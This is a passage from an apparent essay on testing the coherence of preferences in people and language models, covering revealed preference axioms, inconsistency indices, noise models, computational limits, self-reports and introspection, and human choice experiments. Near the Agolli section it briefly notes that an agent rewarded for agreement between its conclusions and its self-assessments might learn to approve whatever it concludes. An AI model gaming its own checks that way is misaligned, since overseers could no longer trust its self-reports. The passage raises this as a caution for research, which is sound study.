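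The general condition is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU). We list pairs of payoffs with the larger one on the left. Each state and each purchase must appear as often on the left as on the right, so that the agent's unknown beliefs and the value it places on an extra token cancel out. We then divide the price of each left-hand payoff by the price of its partner and multiply the results. SARSEU requires this product to be at most 1. In the example we pair $4 with $2 and $7 with $5. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, so the product is 2 and the axiom fails.

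Echenique and Saito prove that choices satisfy SARSEU if and only if they maximize expected utility for some belief that gives every state a positive chance and some increasing, risk-averse utility function over money. An agent whose choices fail the test might therefore still maximize expected utility but enjoy risk. It might also need money more when it rains, which violates Savage's requirement that a prize be equally good in any weather. Echenique and Saito give a weaker axiom for utility that depends on the state, and the two purchases above satisfy it. Andrews adds that some people think an agent facing real uncertainty *should* prefer known risks to unknown ones, which is inconsistent with expected utility.

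Echenique, Imai and Saito report in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most of their human subjects made choices that fit some utility function but did not meet the additional requirements of subjective expected utility.

### How bad is a failure?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single careless purchase can cause a failure. Economists usually measure the size of a failure with Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. They pick a number e between 0 and 1 and count a bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost at most e times what the agent spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no conflict is left. In the rice and beans example, the agent spent $10 each time and the rejected bundle cost $8. The conflict remains at any e above 0.8 but disappears at 0.8, where the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper than the reduced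 budget, so the index is 0.8.

In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum propose measuring how much money a trader could extract from the agent. A trader who knew the agent's habits could buy each of the two bundles on the day it costs $8 and sell it to the agent on the day the agent pays $10 for it. The trader makes $4 on sales of $20, so the *money pump index* is 4/20, or 0.2.

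Here the two measures agree, since an efficiency of 0.8 leaves 0.2. Many empirical papers describe an agent with an efficiency index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to this description. Waste means that the agent could have achieved the same thing for less, but no utility function fits its choices, so it is unclear what it was trying to achieve. It may simply have wanted those bundles. In one of his examples, scaled up here to $10 budgets, the first bundle would have cost $8 at the second's prices, and the second would have cost $5 at the first's. The efficiency index is again 0.8, because ignoring the $8 comparison is enough to break the cycle. But buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved $7 out of $20, or 35%.

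Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by stating more carefully what it measures. They suppose that with each purchase, the agent tries to reach some level of utility as cheaply as it can. If the index is 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function for which the agent could never have saved much more than 20% on any single purchase. For every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase on which the agent could have saved nearly 20%. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends that researchers use it.

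The index describes the worst purchase, however, so it is a poor way to compare agents. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have a Jekyll and a Hyde personality. Hyde spends 10% of the budget on one good and 90% on another, and Jekyll does the opposite. Alice shops as Hyde nine times out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is surely more consistent, but at the prices in the example both score 0.8 on the index. A third measure, the Houtman–Maks index, distinguishes them by counting the purchases in the largest set that satisfies GARP, which is nine out of ten for Alice and five out of ten for Bob.

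In another of Echenique's examples, moving the two personalities' tastes further apart raises the efficiency index. He notes that the money pump index has the same problem. He suggests instead fitting a separate utility function to each purchase and measuring how much the functions have to differ.

There is also no agreed score below which an agent counts as irrational. The economist Hal Varian proposed 0.95, for "sentimental reasons". The index can equal 1 when GARP fails, if one of the comparisons in the cycle is an exact tie. Andrews proves that independent random prices make such ties vanishingly unlikely, as long as the agent spends its whole budget each time and doesn't let one day's prices affect another day's choice. The money pump index doesn't have this flaw, but it can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys.

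### Tests that almost anyone would pass

Some tests are impossible to fail. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, an agent that spends its whole budget each time could not have afforded any of its later bundles earlier, so its purchases can't conflict.

The rice and beans test is only slightly better than that. Suppose an agent divided its $10 completely at random on both days. A third of Monday's possible purchases would have been cheaper on Tuesday, and a third of Tuesday's would have been cheaper on Monday. The agent violates GARP only if it picks from both of these thirds, so it would pass eight times out of nine. Andrews points out that an early test of a language model used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Models can answer many more questions than people can, so such tests are easy to make stricter.

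Researchers often measure a test's power, meaning its chance of catching an incoherent agent, by how well it catches random choice. Echenique shows that a test can be good at this and still miss an agent that changes its mind in a particular way. He describes two tests with three goods. The tests' prices differ only in which good is cheap, so a random agent would do equally well on both. But a shopper who switches between two personalities, Jekyll and Hyde, scores about 0.2 on one test and passes the other.

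### Choices that hide a gap

Most of these tests force the agent to choose. The person torn between law and music has a preferential gap, but will still choose if an experimenter insists. If the person's answers happen not to conflict, Afriat's theorem or a similar one guarantees a utility function that fits them. That function ranks every option, including the ones the person can't compare.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measure completeness, one of the axioms they test, as the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on offer. A model that always replied "A" or "B" would get a perfect score, however many gaps there were in its preferences. This is a useful measure of whether the model follows instructions, but it doesn't measure completeness as the axiom defines it.

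Letting the agent answer "no preference" helps only a little, because an indifferent agent might give the same answer. Improving one option slightly and asking again is more informative. But real agents don't choose the same way every time, so we need a model of their errors to interpret the result.

### Errors and real cycles

A *random utility model* assumes that the agent has a fixed utility for each option but that some random noise affects each choice. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

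P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ))

where τ is the size of the noise. If A and B are equally good, the agent picks each half the time. If A is better by τ, it picks A 73% of the time, and if A is better by 3τ, 95% of the time. The agent is therefore least consistent about options it likes almost equally.

This noise can produce cycles even when the utilities are consistently ordered. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and τ is 1, an agent asked once about each pair will give circular answers about 13% of the time.

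Asking the same questions repeatedly can show whether a cycle is real or due to chance. In this model the odds multiply, so if the agent picks A over B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B over C at the same odds, it must pick A over C at about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. No set of utilities in the model fits an agent that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 70% of the time each.

The same calculation applies to gaps. Suppose that 95% of the time someone picks the law job over the same job at $100 less, and that they are split evenly between law and music. The model then predicts that they will pick music over the lower-paid law job 95% of the time. If they still pick music only about 50% of the time, that suggests a gap, but it isn't proof, because people may make fewer mistakes when two options differ only in pay.

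Buchanan and Foster show that the random utility model is exact for a language model that answers with a single token (a word or part of one). The network gives every possible token a score, and the sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities using the formula above, with the "temperature" setting as τ. If the model's weights are public, researchers can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices. But the formula fits any set of scores for a single prompt. If the model scores the same option differently in another prompt, or when the option comes second in the list, its choices don't reveal a stable utility. Repeating the question with the options in the same order would never uncover an effect of list position, called *position bias*, so experimenters also have to swap the options.

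Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think noise is the wrong model for many human errors, because people deviate from expected utility in systematic ways. For instance, they choose differently when the same options are worded as losses. Researchers could add these biases to their models, but they can't work out which ones to add from the choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann to point out that even favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as *little* as possible. Researchers have to assume something about the errors to separate them from preferences.

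### What counts as the same option

The shopper in the rice and beans example buys more of whichever good is more expensive. That may not be a mistake, because perhaps they like serving their guests something expensive. If so, four bags of beans at $2 each differ, to them, from four bags at $1 each. If we include the price in the description of each bundle, the shopper never turned down on Tuesday what they had bought on Monday, so their choices no longer conflict.

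Broome recommends this for Maurice. It may well describe a particular person correctly, but if experimenters always allowed it, every agent would pass the test. Echenique notes that allowing preferences to change has the same effect, since any choices fit an agent whose tastes may change enough between them.

A coherence test therefore always depends on first deciding which differences matter. Gustafsson would let rationality decide this, but then the test can't be the whole account of what rationality requires. Andrews faces the same decision for language models. He counts it as a violation if a model chooses differently when a problem is reworded, but he doesn't require a model playing an economist to agree with the same model playing a biotechnology expert. He suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions. Both decisions are sensible, but finding out whether the *model*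 has preferences, rather than the characters it plays, would also require comparing its choices across roles.

### Easy checks and hard ones

Testing whether purchases satisfy GARP is tractable, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. We can draw a point for each purchase and an arrow from it to every other bundle that the agent could have afforded at the time. The purchases violate GARP if some loop of arrows includes an arrow to a bundle that was strictly cheaper than the one the agent bought. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma (2012) give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of purchases.

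Finding one loop is much easier than finding the best way to break them all. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove that the efficiency index can be computed quickly, but that two of its rivals cannot unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, published under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average of the money pump index over all the cycles in a dataset is also hard to compute.

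| Check | What it looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch-book program | The bettor's best sure profit | Tractable in the number of events and states |
| GARP | Any conflict between purchases | Tractable |
| Critical cost efficiency index | One reduction, applied to every budget, that removes all conflicts | Tractable |
| SARSEU | A belief and a risk-averse utility function that fit together | Tractable |
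| Varian's index | The smallest separate reductions for each budget | Intractable |
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest set of purchases without a conflict | Intractable, even to approximate within a fixed factor |
| Mean or median money pump index | The typical loss over all cycles | Intractable |

This helps explain why the efficiency index is popular despite its faults. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes Alice from Bob, but it may be impractical for a large dataset. The Dutch-book program can also grow quickly, because each additional event may double the number of states. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations of answers.

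Even when it is easy to check an agent's choices for coherence, it can be very hard for the agent to make coherent choices. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies agents that make many related decisions under risk, such as an investor choosing among dozens of assets. He asks which utility functions such an agent could maximize in a reasonable time. If swapping the income from two assets makes no difference to the investor, and P ≠ NP, the only ones are those that add up a separate utility for each asset:

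u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An investor who cares only about total income fits this formula only if they are neutral toward risk. A risk-averse investor with the same goal therefore can't always find the best portfolio in a reasonable time. If the decisions aren't interchangeable, Camara allows limited interaction between them. For example, a person might work out which sunscreen and, separately, which winter coat they would buy in each place they could live, and then decide where to live.

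Computational limits on coherence are hard to see in a finite set of choices. A 2011 paper by Echenique and colleagues, which Camara discusses, showed that if a consumer's purchases fit any utility function, they also fit one that is tractable to maximize. An agent could therefore pass a budget test yet be unable to stay coherent in larger problems.

Camara also argues that an agent with limited computing power may do better if it isn't coherent. For many goals that are intractable to maximize, known shortcuts guarantee the agent a fraction of the best possible payoff, such as a half or two-thirds. But he proves, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, that no tractable way of choosing can both guarantee some fixed fraction of the best payoff and satisfy the expected-utility axioms. To stay coherent, the agent would have to maximize a simpler utility function instead of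 the one it cares about, and in some cases it would get almost none of the best possible payoff.

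## What self-reports can and cannot show about coherence

An experimenter can observe only so many choices and may find it easier to ask the agent whether its preferences are coherent, but an agent can know each of its preferences without knowing the answer. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea may never have noticed the cycle, because the three choices came up on different days.

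### Collecting and comparing

Coherence is a relation among many preferences, so to check its own coherence an agent has to collect its preferences and compare them. Ten options give 45 pairs, and 120 triples that might contain a cycle. A hundred give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, it needn't look for longer cycles, because any longer cycle includes three options that also form a cycle.

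An agent can check its preferences for cycles more quickly by counting how many comparisons each option wins than by going through the triples. The preferences contain no cycle exactly when all the counts differ. With ten options, the best then wins nine comparisons, the next best eight, and so on down to zero. But the agent needs all 45 preferences to do the count. Few people could keep that many in mind, and a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation has no access to its other answers. An experimenter who collects the answers may therefore find a cycle that the agent couldn't have reported.

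All this covers only transitivity, and checking independence would take endlessly many more comparisons.

An agent might know the rule behind its preferences. For example, if it always prefers the cheaper option, its preferences can't form a cycle, however many options there are. It would then have a strong reason to call its preferences transitive, as long as it is right about the rule.

### Slips that look like cycles

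Suppose an agent has a perfect strict ranking of ten options, but reports each pair correctly only 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. Take any three options that it ranks A, B, C. Its reports form a cycle if it gets A over B and B over C right but says that it prefers C to A. They also form one if it gets the first two pairs wrong and the last one right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

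0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

On average, about 5.7 of the 120 triples will look cyclic, although none of them is. The chance that no triple looks cyclic is only about 16%. With a hundred options, the same error rate makes nearly 7,700 triples look cyclic on average.

Random answers would produce an average of 30 cycles among ten options, so the number of reported cycles is some evidence of how reliable the reports are. But it is poor evidence of whether the agent has a real cycle. If one of the 120 triples were cyclic, the agent would report that cycle about 86% of the time, and would also report an average of 5.65 false ones.

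Asking about each pair three times and taking the majority answer reduces the average number of false cycles from 5.7 to 0.9. This works only if the errors are independent, and an agent that is mistaken about its preferences will give the same wrong answer each time. If errors follow a random utility model, they are most common between nearly equal options, where repeating the question helps least.

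### Consistent reports from a tidy theory

Self-reports can also be consistent when the preferences they describe are not. The man in the 1955 example prefers post A to B and B to C for the higher rank, but C to A for the extra $1,000. Suppose he believes he cares more about rank than money, and answers questions about his preferences on that basis. He will report that he prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These reports are consistent, and they match his choices in two of the three pairs, but he is wrong about A and C, the pair that completes the cycle.

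Any theory that gives each option a score will produce consistent reports, because scores put the options in order. The agent can apply such a theory without examining itself, and its reports will be consistent even if the theory is wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is accurate, but the model may give it only because its developers trained it to.

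Some ways of asking also make an inconsistent answer impossible. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trains a model to choose as various characters would, such as a Gregor Samsa who picks washing machines by their noise, price and three other attributes. It then compares the attribute weights trained into the model, the weights estimated from its choices, and the weights it reports. This is a good test of whether the model can report its weights, but any five weights put all the washing machines in order, so the model cannot report a cycle. The estimation method also returns five weights even if some of the choices are cyclic. The reported weights could therefore closely match the estimated ones even if the choices weren't fully coherent.

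### Why choices may not be enough either

The tests in the previous section assume that an agent chooses what it prefers, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They split an agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives the value of each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns those values into behavior, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior, π, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which

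p(R) = π

Every possible reward function passes this test, because some planner ignores the values and produces π regardless. Here are some pairs that fit any person's behavior:

| Planner | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Has ordinary human biases | Ordinary human goals |
| Has the same biases but pursues the opposite of what the person values | The opposite of ordinary human goals |
| Always takes the best action | Doing exactly what they do |
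| Always takes the worst action | Not doing what they do |
| Ignores values | Nothing |

All five pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching the person for longer can't show which pair is right. That doesn't matter for predicting behavior, but it does for judging whether the person's values are coherent. The man in the 1955 example may value the three posts in a coherent order and make a mistake whenever somebody offers him C for A, or he may have circular preferences and make no mistakes.

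Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The last three pairs in the table take only a few instructions to build from any pair that fits, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the values also takes only a few instructions, so a plausible account of someone's goals is about as simple as its exact opposite. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses any given pair in one symbol.

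Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the plausible pair is much *more* complex than the odd ones. They argue that it would have to specify the exact size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that thousands of years of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple method for finding the pair. These are good reasons to think that the plausible pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too. If people do pursue goals imperfectly, the shortest program that reproduces their behavior may contain those goals, and the odd pairs might then be slightly longer. The conjecture is therefore doubtful. The reversed pair is still a problem, though, because it is about as simple as the plausible one whether or not the conjecture is true.

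*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post that presents the argument less formally, describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until somebody operates a switch, and then presses another. The switch may force the machine to act against its preference, free it to do what it always wanted, or change what it wants. A commenter replied that a pen also behaves differently after someone clicks it, yet nobody attributes preferences to pens. That seems right about the machine. The commenter would apply the idea of a reward to agents that predict the results of their actions and choose accordingly, as a chess program does. But the same ambiguity arises with those agents. A chess program that protects its bishops too carefully may want to keep them, or it may want to win and overestimate their value.

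### Looking inside the agent

Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can help identify its goals, because the same action can fit opposite ones. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

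If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behavior and call if it was below 50%. We would still have to know that the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain in this way.

We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds against the two tens, she probably wants the money. This assumes that she can act sensibly on such simple information, which is far more plausible than assuming that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that choices reveal preferences only together with some assumption about how the agent chooses, but that doesn't make all such assumptions equally good.

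*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* looks in an agent's model of itself for an assumption that could separate its preferences from its biases. It describes an agent whose valuation of an object shifts with an irrelevant random number, although the agent's model of itself doesn't include that number. We might then treat the shift as a bias and the rest of the valuation as what the agent really wants.

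This gives a sensible answer for the random number but is less convincing for the man who thinks he cares more about rank than money. His model of himself leaves out how much $1,000 matters to him. If we trust that model, his preferences are coherent and he makes a mistake whenever he swaps A for C. But if he would happily make the same swap again after we pointed this out, it would be odd to insist that the money only biased him.

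A person's view of their own preferences can also depend on how we ask about them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can affect how people assess their values. They cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's problem. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So whether someone regards their own violation of independence as a mistake may depend on which arguments they have heard.

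With other people, we rarely notice that we are making an assumption. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that we either treat them as rational agents or use our evolved empathy, which predicts other people fairly well. But people have also applied empathy to the weather and concluded that gods existed. It may be just as unreliable for language models, and their self-reports can't simply replace it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their internal states.

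### When a self-assessment overrules the agent

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that an agent can become worse by following its self-assessments whenever they conflict with what it would otherwise do, even if those assessments are usually right. The paper is about conclusions, not preferences. An agent is *epistemically akratic* if it believes something but also believes that it isn't justified in doing so. A designer could prevent this with a veto, a rule that makes the agent give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

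In Agolli's example, an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and each time a reliable evaluator warns it that its reasoning is probably defective. The warning is correct in 900 cases. The agent has an internal signal, like a person's feeling of confidence, that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and only 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The agent keeps a conclusion when the signal is present. Its self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on a different cue, such as a fallible check of the reasoning.

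| Signal | Cue | Sound | Unsound | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But the veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects. Of those, 57 are sound, so most of the vetoes would be mistakes.

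Agolli awards a point for keeping a sound conclusion and deducts a point for keeping an unsound one. The agent scores 95 − 45 = 50 without the veto and 38 − 1 = 37 with it, when it keeps only 39 conclusions. Giving up every conclusion would score 0, and keeping them all would score −800.

The comparison depends on these weights. If the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were two points, the same veto would *raise* the score from 5 to 36. Agolli made up the numbers to show what is possible, and acknowledges that existing research doesn't establish that any current system works this way. The research makes it plausible that a self-assessment could miss useful information. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a classifier that read a model's internal states detected the model's errors better than the model did when asked whether its answers were true, scoring 0.85 to the model's 0.74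 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Reports about preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent with the perfect ranking of ten options always chooses according to it but misreports its preference for 5% of the pairs. Its reports are 95% accurate, but whenever a report disagrees with a choice, the report is wrong. Real cases are harder to judge because we don't know the true ranking.

A disagreement can still show where to look more closely. In Agolli's example, the self-assessment approves 39 of the conclusions the agent keeps, of which one is unsound, and rejects 101, of which 44 are unsound. If the agent reported all 101 rejected conclusions without checking them, it would score 57 − 44 = 13 for them. If it could check each one for a deduction of 0.2 points and report only the sound ones, it would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. An experimenter could likewise return to the pairs on which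 an agent's reports and choices disagree, and reword the questions or offer the choices in a different setting.

Agolli also warns against rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because the agent might learn to approve whatever it concludes. If the man who prefers C to A were rewarded whenever his choices and self-reports agreed, he could learn to report that preference, which would make his reports as circular as his choices. Or he could start choosing A over C, as his theory of himself predicts, which would make his preferences coherent.

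## What people's choices and self-reports show

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have recorded people violating transitivity, independence and related axioms. They still disagree about how many of these violations come from incoherent preferences and how many are slips that people would correct if they noticed them.

### Circular choices and changing minds

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning than the one before but a slightly smaller prize. When choosing between two neighboring gambles, some people ignored the small difference in the odds and took the bigger prize. But when choosing between the first gamble and the last, they found the difference in the odds too large to ignore and took the last. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, and the last to the first. Tversky had selected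 participants who already showed signs of choosing this way, so his experiment shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky presented each pair of options many times. He used a standard called weak stochastic transitivity, under which a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected that people can fail this standard without ever having a circular preference, because they may change their minds between questions.

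Suppose a person spends a third of the time with each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Majority choices can form a cycle even when every ranking behind them is transitive. Suppose people choose according to three equally common rankings, which from best to worst are ABC, BCA and CAB. They will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time.

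Regenwetter's *mixture model* allows a person to move among any set of strict rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) gives the condition that the choices must then meet for every three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The person in the example reaches 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the model allows. If they had made the circular choice 70% of the time on each pair, the total would be 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could explain it. With only three options, the test is easy to pass. Three choice frequencies picked at random would pass two times out of three. The test gets harder with more options, because every set of three has to pass.

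The choice of standard therefore affects who counts as intransitive. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study, sorted its participants by a numerical index of intransitivity. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter argue that no model of how people choose supports the index, and they reclassify the participants using the mixture model and Tversky's standard. The 2022 study applied the mixture model to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items. Their preferences were unstable but transitive.

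Pooling people's answers can also create a false cycle. If three people each hold a different one of the rankings above, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Extracting preference relations from data* (2025) identifies this as the Condorcet paradox, which is better known from elections. A cycle in a group's average answers is therefore no evidence that anyone in the group has circular preferences.

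Drawing on Regenwetter's work, the review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) concludes that violations of transitivity are relatively rare. But some experiments point the other way. Consider three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Prizes | Usually pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 | B |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 | C |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 | A |

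All three gambles pay $5 on average, and each pays more than the next in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes. Someone who always takes the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (2023) reports that Butler and Pogrebna studied people's choices in this kind of problem and concluded that the cycles came from intransitive preferences, not noise. Most people may still have transitive preferences among most things, but follow a rule that goes in circles when an experimenter designs the gambles to bring it out.

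The mixture model also supports only the claim that people's preferences are transitive. If a person's ranking keeps changing, no single utility function fits all their choices, so their choices over time aren't fully coherent.

### Choosing and pricing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another kind of inconsistency in 1971. They gave people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

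Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and would want $6 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to them, their preferences are circular, because they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, value the long shot the same as $6, prefer $6 to $4, and value $4 the same as the safer bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were skeptical of preference reversal. In 1979 they published experiments with real payments and other controls that they thought might eliminate the effect, but it persisted.

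A common explanation is that naming a price makes people focus on the size of the prize, while choosing makes them pay more attention to the odds. If so, a person's choices might be consistent with one another, and so might their prices, even though the two sets imply different rankings. An experimenter who used only one method would miss the conflict. Self-descriptions have a similar problem, because a price is a kind of report about how much someone wants something, and the way the experimenter asks for it can change the answer.

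### How much consistency varies

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest of the budget experiments discussed here, which compared people from many walks of life in a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. For each decision, a computer drew a new budget line at random, which changed how many tokens a person could gain in one account by giving up a token in the other. Choi and colleagues then scored how close each person's choices came to maximizing some utility function, as in the tests based on GARP.

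Scores differed markedly both between social groups and within them. In a 2011 working paper, Choi and colleagues reported higher average scores among men, younger people, and people with more income and education. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for current income, education and family structure, and it changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and a personality test. Consistent choices may help people build wealth, but the study can't rule out that some other trait leads to both.

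Nitsch, Lüpke and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined how stable these differences are, using eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. Their statistic is close to 1 if people who score higher than others on one occasion do so again on the next, and close to 0 if the first score does little to predict the second. By common standards, a value below 0.5 is poor and 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate.

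Splitting the Dutch data in half gave a reliability of 0.50 for the critical cost efficiency index and only 0.16 for the Houtman–Maks index, which counts how many choices fit together. In one of their own experiments, Nitsch and colleagues had 148 people divide money between themselves and their best friend. Participants did this twice in each of three formats (a diagram, a slider and a list of bundles). The reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52 when they repeated a format, and about 0.4 between formats.

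People's scores were still well above those of simulated random choosers, so the low reliability doesn't mean that they chose erratically. Nitsch and colleagues attribute it mainly to how little people differed from one another. When nearly everyone scores high, small changes in scores can change their ranking. The link with wealth could still be real, since random error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But a single test of this kind is a poor basis for calling one person more rational than another.

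### The reasons people give

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the mental processes behind their choices. They thought that when people explain what influenced them, they mostly apply common theories about what would influence anybody. Outsiders who only read a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

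In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated what they called *choice blindness*. They asked people to choose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph. People usually didn't notice, and many explained why they had picked a face they had rejected.

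Those explanations can't have been accurate reports of what caused the choice. They also show that people will give a reason that fits whatever they believe they chose, so a reason that matches the choice is weak evidence of self-knowledge. But a person could be bad at explaining a single choice between two faces and still be good at knowing what they generally care about.

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tested whether people know their own preferences by asking how heavily they had weighed each attribute of an option, then comparing the answers with weights estimated from their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) argues that these studies were flawed because they assumed that everybody scores each option on every attribute and adds up the results. Many people use a shortcut instead. If someone looks only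 at price and says so, researchers who assume that they weigh every attribute may count a correct report as wrong.

### Comparing reported and estimated weights

Morris and colleagues therefore let the method of choosing vary from person to person. Their participants, recruited to match the U.S. population in age, race and gender, made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, so their choices had consequences. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

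Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each one described what they had done:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, and not by how much

Morris and colleagues then fitted the standard model, which adds up weighted scores, to each person's choices, along with models of these shortcuts, alone and in combination. The standard model fitted best for only 40% of people. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine estimated from their choices.

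| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to achieve, but leaving these people out made little difference (second row). People were less accurate at identifying their method, though random guessing would have been right only one time in six.

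These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32.

The averages conceal large differences between people, whose reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. This is partly because nine attributes are too few to give a precise correlation for any one person. Morris and colleagues also checked whether the accurate people had used methods that were easier to describe, had understood the questions better or had made choices that the models fitted more closely. Together these factors explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the traits they measured reliably predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, experience with renting homes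 or choosing movies, and people's own ratings of their insight into themselves. They didn't test the same people twice, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is a lasting trait.

### Would an observer do as well?

Accurate reports don't prove introspective access, because people might work out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers earned more money for better answers, whereas the original participants had earned nothing extra for accuracy.

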